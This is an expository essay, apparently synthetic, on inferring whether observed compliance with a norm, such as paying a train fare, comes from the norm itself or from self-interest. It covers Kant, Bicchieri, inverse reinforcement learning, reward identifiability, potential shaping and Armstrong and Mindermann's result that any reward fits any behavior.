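# Separating norm-following from self-interest in observed behavior

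## The two motives and what an observer can see

People may obey a norm because they care about it, because obeying serves their own interest, or for both reasons. An observer usually sees only the behavior, and separating the two motives means inferring from it how much each contributed. Moral philosophers have long studied this problem. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists now study it too, with experiments and formal models, because they want to predict what people will do when circumstances change and because they build machines that learn from human behavior.

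The standard example is a shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child pays no more than anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant held that this does not come close to showing that he acts from duty, because a prudent shopkeeper with plenty of trade would do the same for his own advantage. The philosopher Velleman, in a commentary on the *Groundwork*, describes two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants more customers. The other would rather shortchange people and refrains only because it would be wrong. An observer who watched both of them give change all day could not tell which was which.

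Kant was sure that his merchant acted from self-interest because he wrote that motive into the story, giving the merchant an advantage in being fair and no special affection for his customers. A real observer would see only the fair price, which does not reveal the motive. Kant acknowledges this difficulty a few pages later, when he calls it "absolutely impossible to settle with complete certainty through experience" whether any dutiful action ever rested on duty alone. Introspection cannot settle it either, because a man may find no motive except duty strong enough to explain his sacrifice and still have acted on some hidden impulse of self-love.

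This claim is about certainty and pure duty. It leaves open whether evidence could make one explanation more likely than another, or whether an observer could estimate the size of each motive in a mixture. Modern work has these more modest aims, and Kant sketched its main method, which is to remove the inclination and see whether the action continues. He imagined a man who helps others because he enjoys it, then supposed that grief had extinguished the man's sympathy, and asked what it would mean if he kept helping. Experimenters have since done roughly this by making people pay to follow a rule.

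### What a norm is

In *The Rules We Live By*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule of behavior as a social norm in a population if enough people know that the rule exists and applies to a given type of situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may be prepared to punish or reward them. Bicchieri restricts the definition to situations with mixed motives, where interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Paying for the train is an example, because each rider saves money by not paying, but all of them lose if nobody pays.

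This preference is conditional. Someone who has it pays the fare in a city where people pay and may well stop in a city where nobody does. By contrast, Bicchieri would go on brushing her teeth out of habit whatever her neighbors did. A moral rule, in her sense of the term, also demands commitment regardless of what others do. Kant's duty is unconditional too, so the motive Bicchieri describes is more modest than the one he despaired of finding. It also depends more on other people's opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a person's own view of what people ought to do from the person's belief about others' views, and reports that often only the belief about others affects behavior.

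Behavior alone does not reveal any of this. People can comply with a norm that does not motivate them, like the first of Velleman's shopkeepers. A norm can also motivate people who are never seen complying with it. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay, and hunted alone so that they would not have to share. An observer who counted acts of reciprocity might have found almost none and concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though they planned their work around avoiding its obligations.

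People who comply because of a norm can still have different reasons. Bicchieri lists fear of sanctions, the wish to please, and acceptance of other people's expectations as legitimate. These reasons usually occur together, which makes them hard for an observer to separate. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, norms typically appear as regularities in behavior that social sanctions and social pressure keep in place. Breaking a norm is therefore likely to bring a penalty, which gives people a selfish reason to do what the norm requires. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter on legal compliance in the book *Can the Public Be Trusted?*, also notes that people often comply for several reasons, which makes the dominant one hard to identify. As a practical test, it treats compliance as internalized when it happens without monitoring.

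An economist might object that if "preference" is only a name for a pattern of choice, then two people who choose alike have the same preference, and there is nothing left to explain. Bicchieri replies that the motive still matters, to policymakers among others, and that researchers can find it by putting the same people in a further experiment where the candidate motives would lead to different choices. That seems right, but it means the original behavior was not enough to identify the motive.

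### From behavior to reward

In this kind of inference, computer scientists call the person being observed the demonstrator. The demonstrator is in some situation, or state, s, and takes some action, a. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes the demonstrator's behavior completely but does not include motives. A reward, R(s,a), is a number for how much the demonstrator wants to take action a in state s.

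Something has to connect the two, since people with the same wants can act differently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word planner for whatever process turns a reward into a policy. The planner holds all the demonstrator's rationality, irrationality and bias, and it is convenient to put the demonstrator's beliefs there as well. Writing g for the planner:

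π = g(R)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behavior to reward. The observer has the policy or a sample of it, along with a model of the environment, assumes some planner, and infers the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently arrived at much the same mathematics while estimating people's preferences from their choices over time. The method works at scale. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, researchers inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. But IRL needs the assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without one, any reward can fit the behavior.

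The usual assumption is noisily rational choice. The demonstrator tends to pick better options but does not always pick the best one, and the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value times a consistency parameter, β:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s,a) is the value of the action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted future gains the demonstrator can expect from it. For a one-off choice, value and reward are the same. The demonstrator chooses at random when β is zero and more reliably chooses the highest-value action as β grows.

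Rawat and Rust note that economists and IRL researchers explain the noise differently. In the economists' models, the person always takes the best option, but the observer can't see some of what makes it best (a headache, a missing wallet), so the choice only looks random. IRL researchers get the same formula by adding a direct preference for randomness to the reward. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would have such a preference, and for people the economists' explanation is easier to believe.

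A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. If two rewards produce exactly the same policy, watching longer will not separate them, and the most an observer can report is the identified set, the collection of all explanations that fit equally well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards can lead to the same best policy. This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice and no ranking of the options.

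Separating the motives asks for more than IRL normally delivers, because the total reward is only the starting point:

R(s,a) = R_self(s,a) + R_norm(s,a)

The selfish component, R_self, depends on the demonstrator's own material outcomes, including the penalties they expect. The norm component, R_norm, depends on whether the demonstrator complies with the norm, regardless of the material outcome. Adding the two assumes that they don't interact, which would be false for someone whose sense of obligation weakened once a fine was attached. Some motives also don't fit neatly into either component. A person who complies to win approval gains nothing material, yet would stop if nobody were looking. The formula also leaves out altruism and benevolence, which Bicchieri separates from the motive to follow a norm.

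### The ticket example

A small case makes the formulas concrete. A rider takes the same train every day. A ticket costs 3 units of money. There are no gates, but on each trip there is a probability p that an inspector comes through, and a rider without a ticket then pays a fine of 60. The rider knows p and weighs the fine at its expected cost, 60p. Complying with the norm that riders pay their way is worth n units to this rider, so n is the sum that would just make up for breaking it. (Bicchieri keeps "social norm" for informal rules. The norm here is the shared expectation that people pay, which exists alongside the transport company's official rule.)

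| Action | Selfish component | Norm component | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket | −3 | n | n − 3 |
| Ride without one | −60p | 0 | −60p |

Buying beats not buying by (n − 3) − (−60p), which is n + 60p − 3. With only two options, the formula for noisily rational choice depends on nothing but this difference and β:

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(n + 60p − 3)))

When the difference is zero, the rider buys a ticket half the time. Each extra percentage point of inspection adds 0.6 units in favor of buying, the same effect as 0.6 more units of attachment to the norm. A researcher on the platform can count how often the rider buys and read the price and the fine off a poster, but can't observe n and β, which are in the rider's head. In a realistic version, p would be there too, because the rider responds to the inspection rate they believe in, and that belief is part of the planner.

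### Why a learner needs the parts

Kant cared about the merchant's motive for a practical reason: conformity without the right ground is "only contingent and precarious", because a motive that happens to produce lawful actions today will produce unlawful ones when circumstances change. The literature on legal compliance similarly argues that people with what it calls intrinsic motivation need less monitoring and that their compliance is more resilient. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* repeats this argument but expresses doubt about how far it goes, partly because of evidence such as a field experiment by Barak Ariel. In that experiment, neither letters making moral arguments nor letters threatening penalties significantly improved taxpayers' reporting. When an appeal to a norm fails to change behavior, this suggests that the norm component is hard to strengthen on request, but it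 does not show that the norm had no influence beforehand.

Economists met the same issue in forecasting. A summary of past behavior predicts well as long as incentives don't change, and Rawat and Rust acknowledge that it can also predict behavior after some changes if incentives have varied enough in the past. They give Denmark as an example where incentives had not varied enough. It has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, so past behavior offered little guide to what would happen if the tax fell. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore used car owners' behavior under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated from those preferences what the same people would do under other rates.

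The rider on the train shows how badly copying can fail. Suppose β is 1, n is 2, and inspectors turn up on one trip in ten. The difference in favor of buying is 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, and the rider buys a ticket about 99 percent of the time. If the company then withdraws its inspectors, the difference drops to −1 and the rider buys about 27 percent of the time. A program that had copied the rider's earlier behavior would still predict 99 percent, as would one that had stored the total motive, a net 5 units in favor of buying, without recording where the 5 came from.

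The case for separating the reward into its parts is even stronger for an artificial agent that must act as well as predict. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that designers often prefer a learned reward to a copied policy when an agent has to work in new environments. But an agent given the rider's whole reward would have the rider's reluctance to pay 3 units as well as the rider's respect for the norm, and it would dodge the fare nearly three times in four on a line without inspectors. An agent given only the norm component would have a reward difference of 2 in favor of buying, with or without inspectors, and would buy about 88 percent of the time. The other 12 percent comes from noise in the rider's choices, which a designer also has no reason to copy.

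*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies a version of this idea to altruism. In its model, each person weighs their own welfare against that of others. Once researchers have separated a person's own rewards from the weight they put on other people, they can generate new behavior at any level of altruism, including levels that no demonstrator displayed. Researchers could do the same with a norm, but somebody would still have to decide which parts to keep. The rider's behavior is not enough to decide this, because reluctance to pay 3 units might be stinginess or a reasonable objection to an unfair fare.

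## Why behavior in one setting does not fix the two parts

Suppose the observer can watch as many trips as they like and knows that the rider is noisily rational, with correct beliefs about the inspection rate. Even then, the rider's behavior in one setting does not determine how much of it comes from the norm and how much from self-interest. Real observers rarely know this much, and unknown biases make the problem harder.

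Counting the unknowns suggests that behavior in one setting is not enough to recover both parts of the reward. Rawat and Rust count |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers in a policy for |S| states with |A| actions in each, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A reward has |S||A| numbers, and splitting it in two doubles that. For a rider who faces one situation with two possible actions, the observer learns a single number, the share of trips with a ticket, and wants to recover four rewards and β from it. Knowing the fare and the fine still leaves two unknowns, n and β, with only one observed number.

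### Moving value between the components

The simplest problem is that the rider acts on the total. Take any function d(s,a), add it to the selfish component and subtract it from the norm component:

R_self + R_norm = (R_self + d) + (R_norm − d)

Different combinations of self-interest and norm-following can add up to the same total reward, and so produce the same behavior. Suppose two people ride the same train. One pays the full 3 units for a ticket and values compliance at 2, so buying is worth −1 to her in total. The other does not care about the norm, but his employer refunds 2 of the 3 units, so buying is also worth −1 to him. If they are equally consistent, they will buy tickets equally often at any inspection rate. Even an observer who knew the total reward exactly would not know which of them cared about the norm.

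An observer who knew about the refund could resolve the ambiguity, because it goes away once one of the components is known from outside the behavior. In the ticket example, the poster gives the fare and the fine, but it does not list everything the rider has at stake. Any selfish consequence that the observer overlooks is counted in the estimate of the norm component, n. If queuing at the ticket machine takes time worth 1 unit to the rider, and the observer leaves this out, the estimate of n is 1 too low. If getting caught also means missing a connection worth 10 units, then at a 10 percent inspection rate, leaving this out makes the estimate 1 too high.

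The same thing happens with the noise in the rider's choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the noise scales match, the economists' and the IRL researchers' accounts of this noise agree on the probability of every sequence of states and actions, so an observer may use whichever is more convenient. The economists' account assumes that the influences the observer can't see average out to zero for each option. If they favor buying on average, perhaps because the rider likes having a receipt, that average becomes part of the estimated reward, and the observer can't distinguish it from attachment to the norm.

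### One compliance rate fits many riders

Now suppose that the fare and the fine really are all the rider has at stake, apart from the norm. The observer watches for a year at an inspection rate of 10 percent and finds that the rider buys a ticket on 88 percent of trips. The formula for noisily rational choice turns this into one equation:

β(n + 60 × 0.1 − 3) = β(n + 3) = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

For every n above −3, some β satisfies the condition. The last column of this table shows what each rider would do if the inspectors went away.

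| Norm component n | Consistency β | Buys at 10% inspection | Buys with no inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 88% | 2% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 88% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 88% | 62% |

The rider with n = −1 slightly enjoys breaking the rule, but responds sharply to money and so mostly pays. The rider with n = 5 cares more about the norm than about the fare, but chooses erratically. Both buy a ticket on 88 percent of trips, so the observer can't tell whether the norm component is positive or negative. The observer can conclude from the compliance rate only that buying is the better option overall for the rider.

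The general reason is that noisily rational choice depends only on values multiplied by β. Rawat and Rust write the same formula with σ, the spread of the unseen influences, in place of 1/β, so that choice depends only on the ratio Q/σ. A common convention is to set this scale to 1 and measure all rewards in units of noise. This works for describing the rider's present behavior, but it does not recover n, because the observer no longer knows how much a unit of money matters to the rider on the new scale. If w is the weight on money and m the weight on compliance, the year of observation gives 3w + m = 2, which is still one equation with two unknowns.

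### Penalties now, benefits later

So far the rider has made isolated choices. When one choice affects later ones, value can also move through time without changing behavior. Potential shaping replaces the reward R with

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Here Φ, the potential, is any bounded function of the state, s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The demonstrator gains Φ(s) in the current state and, on leaving it, loses the discounted average of Φ(s′).

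The theorem is that, for a known β and a fixed environment, two rewards lead to the same noisily rational policy if and only if they differ by a term of this form. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in econometrics and to Cao and colleagues (2021) in IRL. The proof is short. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s before choosing an action, so that

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s,a))

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

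Shaping raises Q(s,a) by exactly Φ(s) for every action in a state, so it does not change the action probabilities. If Q(s,a) rises by Φ(s), then V(s) also rises by Φ(s), by the first equation. In the second equation, the shaped reward adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] and the higher future value adds γE[Φ(s′)], for a total of Φ(s). The raised values therefore satisfy both equations, and with γ below 1 they are the only bounded solution. Conversely, if two rewards give the same probabilities, their Q-values in a state can differ only by an amount that is the same for every action. Writing that amount as Φ(s) in the second equation gives the shaping formula.

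For a two-step example, take a line without inspectors. In step one the rider buys a ticket for 3 units or rides without one. In step two the rider renews a travel card, and the company can see whether the rider bought that ticket. Ignoring discounting, here are two explanations of the same rider:

| | Bad conscience now | Good standing later |
|---|---|---|
| Step one: buy a ticket | −3 | −3 |
| Step one: ride without one | −4 | 0 |
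| Step two: renew with a clean record | 0 | 4 |
| Step two: renew after a missing ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Total for buying | −3 | 1 |
| Total for not buying | −4 | 0 |

A potential of 4 at the start and on a clean record, and of 0 on a bad one, turns the left column into the right. Buying is better by 1 in both columns, so with β = 1 the rider buys 73 percent of the time. In the left column, the rider would feel 4 units of guilt, which belongs to the norm component. In the right column, the company gives customers with clean records a discount of 4 units, and the motive is entirely selfish. Checking the company's price list would settle this case, but good standing often brings benefits that aren't on any price list, such as leniency from the staff.

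The two explanations predict different behavior when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust point out that this is true of rewards that differ only by shaping, once actions lead to different states than before. If the company stopped keeping records, a rider with a bad conscience would still buy 73 percent of the time, while a rider who had been buying for the discount would buy about 5 percent of the time.

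A choice with no later consequences is more informative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze problems with a fixed number of steps and set the potential after the last step to zero. At that last step, shaping can only add the same amount to every action, so the rider's choice reveals how the immediate rewards compare. To use this, the observer has to know that nothing follows and assume that the rider's conscience works the same way there as on ordinary trips.

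Economists usually determine the potential by choosing an anchor action, whose reward they claim to know in every state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. The ratio of choice probabilities gives the difference in value between each action and the anchor. The anchor's known reward then fixes the level of these values, and all the other rewards can be calculated. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which behavior the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a model that assumes the wrong reward for the anchor still fits the data perfectly and can give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

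Both descriptions are accurate, but the warning matters more for separating motives. An observer who assumes that renewing the travel card is worth nothing, whatever the record, has ruled out the discount as a motive and will therefore attribute the behavior to conscience. Even a correct anchor recovers only the total reward, not how that reward divides between the two components.

IRL researchers have tried to learn the potential from the data. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's moves from a program's, and builds the classifier's score from one part for the reward and one for the potential. Rawat and Rust report that a simulated four-legged ant with two legs disabled found a new crawling gait using a reward recovered with this method. An older method that did not separate the parts failed completely at the same task.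 But by Kang's analysis, the method's guarantee requires four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, its states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact optimum. The first condition fits norms poorly, because they are mostly about what people do. Rawat and Rust note that when the reward depends on actions, a change in the potential can offset a change in the reward part.

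### When the norm and self-interest line up

Observers seldom estimate a separate number for every state and action. More often they describe each option by a few features and estimate one weight per feature, which rules out most of the shifting described so far. Let x be the rider's material gain from complying in some situation and z the strength of the norm's demand there. Then

log(P / (1 − P)) = w_self x + w_norm z

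where P is the probability of complying and the weights include β. The value of the norm in money is w_norm / w_self.

Each situation gives one such equation. The pairs (x, z) form the rows of a matrix X, whose entries are the differences in features between complying and not complying. The data determine both weights if and only if X has rank 2, meaning that neither column is a multiple of the other. Otherwise, the features are collinear.

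Suppose the rider makes short trips and long ones. On a long trip the fare and the fine are both double, so at a 10 percent inspection rate the material gain from buying is 3 on a short trip and 6 on a long one. Suppose also that the norm's demand doubles, because the rider would be cheating the company out of twice as much:

X = [3 1; 6 2], with determinant 3 × 2 − 1 × 6 = 0

The observer sees the rider buy on 88 percent of short trips and 98 percent of long ones, so the left-hand sides of the equations are about 2 and 4. Three kinds of rider fit these values: one who cares only about money (weights of 2/3 on money and 0 on the norm), one who cares only about the norm (0 and 2), and one who cares about money but dislikes the norm (1 and −1). Observing more trips of these two lengths would not show which kind of rider this is.

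Now suppose instead that a breach is a breach, however long the ride:

X = [3 1; 6 1], with determinant 3 × 1 − 1 × 6 = −3

The only explanation for the same percentages is now that the rider does not care about the norm. If the rider had bought tickets on 95 percent of long trips rather than 98, the weights would have been 1/3 and 1, and the norm would have been worth 3 units. The two matrices describe the same trains and the same rider, and differ only in the observer's assumption about how the obligation grows with distance. That assumption determines whether the weights are identifiable.

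The second matrix also shows that the observer can sometimes separate the weights even when the norm and self-interest agree. On both kinds of trip, buying a ticket is in the rider's material interest and the norm demands it. But the material stakes vary between trips while the norm's demand does not, and a noisy rider complies more reliably when more is at stake. A rider whose choices had no noise would buy a ticket every time, and the observer could not tell why from the percentages.

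Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of the rank condition for demonstrators who make sequences of choices. They build a matrix from feature advantages, which measure how much more of a feature an action leads to, now and later, than the demonstrator's usual behavior does. A change in the weights leaves behavior the same exactly when this matrix maps the change to zero. For isolated choices, this reduces to the condition on X. The set of undetectable changes does not depend on the demonstrator's true weights, so an observer can check a proposed set of situations before collecting data. The condition can fail even when two features look different. In the travel card example, a feature for guilt now and a feature for good standing later have quite different entries but the same advantages, so no data from that setting can separate their weights.

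Features that are almost collinear cause a milder form of the same problem. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to the number of observed sequences, but their error measure gives little importance to directions the data barely cover. An observer may therefore know the combined influence of money and the norm quite precisely but have only a vague idea of how much each contributes.

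Very compliant people are hard to study because each observation of them provides little information. In a yes-or-no choice, the information in one observation is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the person complies. This is 0.25 for someone who complies half the time and about 0.01 for someone who complies 99 percent of the time. Other things equal, the observer needs about 25 times as many observations of the second person to learn as much.

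### Norms that depend on the past

All of this assumes that the observer can write the norm as a reward on current states and actions. Many norms don't fit that form. Whether a person ought to return a favor, keep a promise or take the next turn depends on what happened earlier. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) argues that standard IRL cannot learn norms like these, because it assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the reward.

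Kasenberg and colleagues use the example of a simulated robot that should give a person care if and only if the person's latest signal asked for it. At each step, the person consents with probability 0.1, withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care in the previous step, but not earlier signals. The researchers generated 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each using a program that followed the norm, then ran a standard IRL algorithm on them. In each of 500 repetitions, the learned behavior was wrong in 30 to 70 percent of steps.

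This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learned reward had one feature for each of the six states and so could not depend on the robot's action. In this environment, the next state depends on the action and on chance, but not on the current state. With a reward that depends only on the state, the same action is therefore best in every state. The robot can only learn to give care always or never (or to be indifferent), and it will then be wrong about half the time. A reward on states and actions together could have done much better, because a simple rule satisfies the norm: obey the signal if there is one, and otherwise repeat the previous action.

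But a robot following the rule would repeat any mistake until the next signal, whereas one that remembered the person's wishes would correct itself at the next step. So the objection does hold for demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes, as noisily rational people do.

One could enlarge the state to include the latest signal, which would make the norm an ordinary reward on states and actions. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but argue that nobody knows in advance which parts of the past an unfamiliar norm will make relevant, and that a designer who did know would nearly know the norm already. Putting the entire past into the state wouldn't work either, because the demonstrator would then never be in the same state twice.

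Their alternative, norm inference, searches for a formula in temporal logic, a formal language with expressions such as "always" and "until". It then converts the formula into a small machine that stores only what the formula requires. They concede that the search is slow, and they did not use it to recover the care norm from the demonstrations.

The reply is right about what a reward can represent, and the answer to it is fair about what an observer is likely to know. Neither point addresses a drawback of enlarging the state, which is that each state added to keep track of the past brings another free value of the potential. The travel card example added such a state to record the missing ticket, and that is why a bad conscience could be mistaken for an interest in discounts.

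Inferring logical norms instead of rewards does not reveal the motive either. In another experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues placed a demonstrator on a four-by-four grid, gave each cell a random reward, and had the demonstrator maximize reward without following any norm. Norm inference still produced norms, and in many of the 50 trials a program that followed an inferred norm collected about as much reward as the demonstrator had. Kasenberg and colleagues count this in the method's favor, since a made-up norm can still be useful for prediction. But an observer who wanted to know why the demonstrator acted that way would wrongly conclude that it was following a norm.

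## When the person's way of choosing is also unknown

So far the observer has known that the rider chooses noisily but with a correct idea of the inspection rate. In practice, a rider may misjudge the risk of being caught, act out of habit, or fail to do what they want, and each of these changes what the observer can infer about the motive from the tickets.

### Three riders with the same record

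At a 10 percent inspection rate, a rider with n = 2 and β = 0.4 buys a ticket on 88 percent of trips. Two very different riders have the same record. The last column shows what each would do after learning that the inspectors were gone.

| Rider | Norm component n | Planner | Buys at 10% inspection | Buys with no inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-follower | 2 | Correct belief, β = 0.4 | 88% | 40% |
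| Worried egoist | 0 | Believes 13.3%, β = 0.4 | 88% | 23% |
| Would-be cheat | −4 | Buys by habit on 80% of trips, otherwise β = 0.4 | 88% | 81% |

The egoist does not care about the norm, but he thinks inspectors come through on 13.3 percent of trips. He therefore expects to lose 8 units by riding without a ticket, while a well-informed rider would expect to lose 6. This extra expected loss of 2 units has the same effect as the 2 units of weight the norm-follower gives to the norm.

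The would-be cheat enjoys breaking the rule so much that, at a 10 percent inspection rate, she would be 1 unit better off without a ticket. But on four trips out of five, she buys one before thinking about it. On the remaining trips she buys one 40 percent of the time, so she has a ticket on 88 percent of trips overall. Of these three riders, she least wants to comply, yet she is the one who keeps complying, contrary to Kant's view that conformity without the right motive is precarious.

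Watching the riders at other inspection rates may not separate the first two. Suppose the egoist always overestimates the rate by 3.3 percentage points. His expected fine is then 60p + 2, and he behaves exactly like the norm-follower at every inspection rate, even zero (though he would then have to believe that a few inspections still happened). Changing the fine would separate the two if his overestimate stayed the same, because it adds 2 units only when the fine is 60. But an observer who may choose any planner can suppose that the overestimate shrinks as the fine grows, so that the riders match again. That planner is contrived, but the rider's purchases don't rule it out.

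### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result. They assume that the observer doesn't know the planner but does know the environment and the person's complete policy π, so further observation would add nothing. An explanation is a pair (g, R) of a planner and a reward, and it is compatible with the policy if g(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner g such that g(R) = π.

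To prove it, let g be the planner that returns π for every reward. This planner is compatible with any reward R, so the behavior rules out no rewards, only planners that could never produce π.

The three riders above have quite ordinary planners, yet their norm components range from −4 to 2. Nobody chooses like the planner in the proof, but the theorem shows how much the norm component can vary if the observer assumes nothing.

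More data can cure some ambiguities in IRL, such as those that disappear when the observer sees the best policy in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this one need not disappear, because a planner can include a different mistake for every environment. They compare it to Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without a further assumption. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing π given a reward R is

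P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, g) P(g)

where the sum runs over planners. The observer cannot calculate this without P(g), a prior judgment of how likely each way of choosing is.

The ambiguity matters most for a program that acts on the reward it infers. Its regret is the value it loses by following a policy π when the true reward is R:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

A policy's regret under a reward is the gap between its value and V*, the value of the best policy. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy π, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This is easy to show if rewards can be reversed. Let M be the largest possible regret and R a reward under which it occurs, so M is the gap between the best and worst policies for R. The regret of π under R is its gap from the best policy. Reversing the reward reverses the ranking of policies,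 so the regret of π under −R is its gap from the worst policy for R. The two gaps add up to M, so one of them is at least M/2.

Suppose a program buys tickets on the rider's behalf and doesn't know whether buying is better by 5 units or worse by 5. If it tosses a coin to decide, it loses 2.5 units on average either way, and no other policy has a smaller average loss in the worst case. A program with good reason to think one of the rewards much more likely could expect to do far better, so the obvious next step is to look for such a reason.

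### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists who face many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then exhibit three explanations that fit any policy and are almost as simple as an explanation can be. These are the three, for a rider who always buys a ticket:

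| Planner | Reward | The rider on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing, and buys tickets anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Wants only to do what they in fact do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Hates buying tickets and always does what they hate most |

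Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The second is the most misleading for separating motives, because it rewards buying a ticket whatever the fare or the fine. An observer who accepted it would attribute the rider's entire motive to the norm component and conclude that the rider was a moral saint. The norm component is absent from the first pair and negative in the third.

Applying the planner of the simplest compatible explanation to its reward produces π. A program that produces π needs only a few more lines to produce any of the degenerate pairs, such as "return π" for the first planner or "give 1 if the action matches π" for the second reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant c longer than the simplest explanation, where c is the length of those extra lines. The proof of this assumes that the programming language can express the extra lines briefly.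 Some such condition is necessary, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is written "0" and everything else takes pages.

A similar trick reverses the reward. For any planner g, define −g as the planner that first flips the sign of the reward and then does what g would do:

(−g)(−R) = g(R) = π

If the pair (g, R) is compatible with the behavior, so is (−g, −R), and their descriptions differ in length by at most c. Saying that a person wants to obey the norm and mostly succeeds is therefore about as simple an explanation as saying that they want to break it and reliably do the opposite of what they want.

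Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the first pair. It does not exclude the other two either if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but this requirement has no clear justification, and one could get around it by using the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the other half.

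A simplicity prior would favor a wrong explanation over a reasonable one only if the reasonable explanation were considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. By "reasonable" they mean in agreement with human judgments about who is being rational, and they argue that these judgments are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves. Finally, philosophers and economists have searched for a very long time for a simple rule to infer what people want from their behavior, and haven't found one.

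These arguments are weaker than the proofs. A reasonable explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior, because the behavior is complex too. If people do have wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for π might begin by computing both. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true explanation and be slightly longer than it. The long failure to find a rule is not decisive either, since physics is unfinished too, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

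In physics, too, one can "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens. Such degenerate explanations could be a reason to distrust simplicity about motives without being a reason to distrust it everywhere. The follow-up essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that prediction does not depend on choosing between theories that make identical predictions. A program that serves the rider does have to choose, because (g, R) and (−g, −R) predict the same purchases but lead to opposite recommendations. Physicists are in a similar position only when they ask what would have happened under other conditions, and they can often answer that by running the experiment.

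A defender of the conjecture can also argue that a reasonable explanation determines both the policy and how far each action falls short of what the person wants. A program that only had to produce the policy could omit the shortfalls. Whether that would make it shorter depends on how human behavior arises, and nobody knows that well enough to settle the conjecture.

The reversed reward remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program, a reversal that added ten bits would start out about a thousand times less likely than the original. That might be good enough in practice, but the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and no observation of the person would change the odds.

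The theorem still applies if we ask the rider why they pay, because their answer is also behavior. "I pay because it's right" is evidence of a norm component only if the rider is sincere and knows their own motives, which is an assumption about the planner. That assumption is sensible in many cases, but it can fail when, as Kant warned, self-love is a hidden motive.

### When the norm works through habit

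The would-be cheat's habit was part of her planner, so it did not count towards her norm component. That may be unfair to her, because the norm may have created the habit. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) uses reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, to describe competing theories of why people comply with norms and to identify the mental variables that a norm might change. A norm could change what a person finds rewarding, but in this framework it could also act through habits, which people form by repeating actions that have brought them rewards.

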